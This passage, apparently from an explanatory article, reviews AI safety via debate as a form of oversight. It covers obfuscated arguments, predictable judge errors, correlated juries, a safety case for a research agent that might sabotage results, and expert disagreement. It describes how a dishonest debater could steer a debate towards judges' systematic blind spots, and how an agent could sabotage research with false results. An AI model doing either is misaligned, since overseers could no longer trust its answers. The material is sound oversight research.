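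The guarantee therefore requires **stability**, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion. A long chain in which every step must be true isn't stable, but a conclusion supported by several separate lines of evidence may be. Irving also requires that the argument be compact and that Alice know how to answer the claims correctly.

Prover-estimator debate thus avoids accepting obfuscated arguments, but an honest prover with only a long, fragile argument may still lose. The protocol replaces some false acceptances with false rejections. This is probably better for training, since false acceptances do more damage, but it limits which true conclusions debate can support.

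*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes that limit more exactly for a related type of debate, in which debaters repeatedly divide a problem into parts. It shows that a measure called fractional block sensitivity determines which problems such debates can settle efficiently. Roughly, the measure is high when changing a few answers would change the conclusion. For a chain of 1,001 true steps that must all hold, it is 1,001. For a majority vote among 1,001 findings that all agree, it is about 2, because at least 501 would have to change to reverse the result. If the vote is split 501 to 500, changing any one of the 501 would reverse it, so the measure is 501.

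In this protocol, Bob only has to understand Alice's argument well enough to pick parts that matter to the conclusion, and he can do this without knowing which of her answers are wrong. The limit applies when the protocol can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers, so a method that used more information about how people judge might do better.

### Errors that debaters can predict

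All these protocols still depend on the judge's answers to the final questions. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), argues that debaters can exploit a judge's systematic errors by steering the argument towards questions the judge predictably gets wrong.

Random errors are much less dangerous than systematic ones. If a judge is right 70% of the time on a question and each attempt is independent, the majority of 25 attempts will be right 98% of the time. If the judge always makes the same mistake on that question, asking 25 times won't help.

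Suppose a judge is wrong 5% of the time, and a dishonest debater can choose which of 20 questions the debate ends on. If the judge is equally likely to err on every question, the choice makes no difference. If the judge is always wrong on a particular 5% of questions, and the debater knows which ones, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that the 20 include at least one of them. The table extends this hypothetical example to juries of three that decide by majority vote.

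| Judges | Error if the final question is random | Error if the dishonest debater chooses from 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, random errors | 5% | 5% |
| One judge, systematic errors | 5% | 64% |
| Three jurors, same systematic errors | 5% | 64% |
| Three jurors, unrelated systematic errors | 0.7% | 14% |

The judges in the first three rows would have the same error rate on an ordinary accuracy test, even though those in two of the rows can be manipulated.

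The last row supports using diverse juries. Voudouris proposes "debate-by-jury" as a partial remedy, which works when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated. If jurors share a bias, voting can make errors more likely. When 60% of people have the same wrong intuition about a question, a jury of 25 drawn from that population will get it wrong about 85% of the time.

The error rates of individual jurors therefore don't show whether a jury will help. Researchers also have to measure how often jurors make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) did this for language models that judged pairs of answers. In juries made up of one Qwen3 model, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 on one dataset. With a correlation of ρ between each pair, n jurors are worth roughly

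n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.95, 25 jurors are worth about 1.05. Juries with different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. In *SLMJury*, the best jury of three different models was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than its best member.

People from different backgrounds may share fewer blind spots, but the earlier experiments with human groups didn't test juries against a debater who was looking for those blind spots. Changing how jurors work might also help. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, judges who mentioned physical evidence in their explanations were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, although those who mentioned it may simply have been better judges.

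Another approach is to accept only arguments that would still hold if some verdicts were wrong. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a statement and Bob argues against it. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of all questions as unreliable, and if the debate reaches one of them, he supplies the answer himself. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if her argument holds for every possible set of errors of that size.

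It is hard to decide what ε is a fraction of. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could produce strange questions that fall mostly within that 1%. In the online discussion of the proposal, a commenter raised the opposite problem, that Bob might be able to mark every question relevant to a dispute and defeat a true claim, because those questions are a tiny fraction of all possible questions. The commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. One reply suggested raising ε until the system could no longer do useful work, then lowering it slightly.

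### How much error training can tolerate

Buhl and colleagues examine what debate would have to achieve in practice in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by producing false results. It rests on four claims:

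- The agent has become good at debate.
- Being good at debate means that it is mostly honest.
- It won't become much less honest while in use.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

The last claim matters because the word "mostly" in the second allows for some dishonest answers. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 results and each has a 0.1% chance of being dishonest. The chance of at least one dishonest result is 63%, so this agent shouldn't do work in which one bad action could cause a disaster. But if sabotage required at least ten dishonest results, the chance of getting that many would be about one in nine million. That figure depends on the dishonest results being independent. If the agent has learned one lie that works on every reviewer, all ten could occur together.

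UK AISI's summary of the paper accordingly limits the argument to low-stakes contexts. It also lists requirements for debate, including a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and exploration guarantees (assurance that training tries enough strategies to find the winning ones).

The safety case doesn't imply a maximum acceptable error rate for judges, because the kind of error matters too. If a judge makes random mistakes 30% of the time, training still favours right answers. But if a judge always accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one on 1% of questions, training would teach the agent to answer those questions wrongly. The second judge is more accurate, but could be more dangerous if the agent can steer its work towards those questions.

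### Questions on which experts disagree

The theory assumes that if debaters keep dividing a question, they eventually reach something a person can judge correctly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this often won't be true of research on AI safety. For example, one part of a safety assessment might be deciding whether an experiment on a specially trained model is relevant, and how relevant, to whether the next system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts could know every detail of the experiment and still disagree. Dividing a question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say it isn't known how far this is true of such research.

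Combining the parts also requires judgement. Suppose each of ten papers provides evidence that halves the odds that a system is unsafe. If we start from even odds and treat the papers as independent, the risk is about 0.1%. But if they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and would provide no evidence if it were, the risk is about 5%. A debate that checks each paper separately could reach ten correct verdicts and still miss this shared dependence.

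A diverse jury may help when experts disagree because they make different mistakes, but it is less clear what the jury should do when experts disagree about what matters. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists contested values and biased judgement as separate obstacles. On questions of value, a majority vote shows which view is more common among the jurors, but there may be no answer key to show whether the majority was wrong.

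Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of test for questions that have an answer. Researchers could use tasks that specialists can judge reliably but other people can't, and measure whether an oversight protocol helps the non-specialists. They could also use research projects completed after a model's training data ends, so that the researchers know the outcome but the training data doesn't include it.
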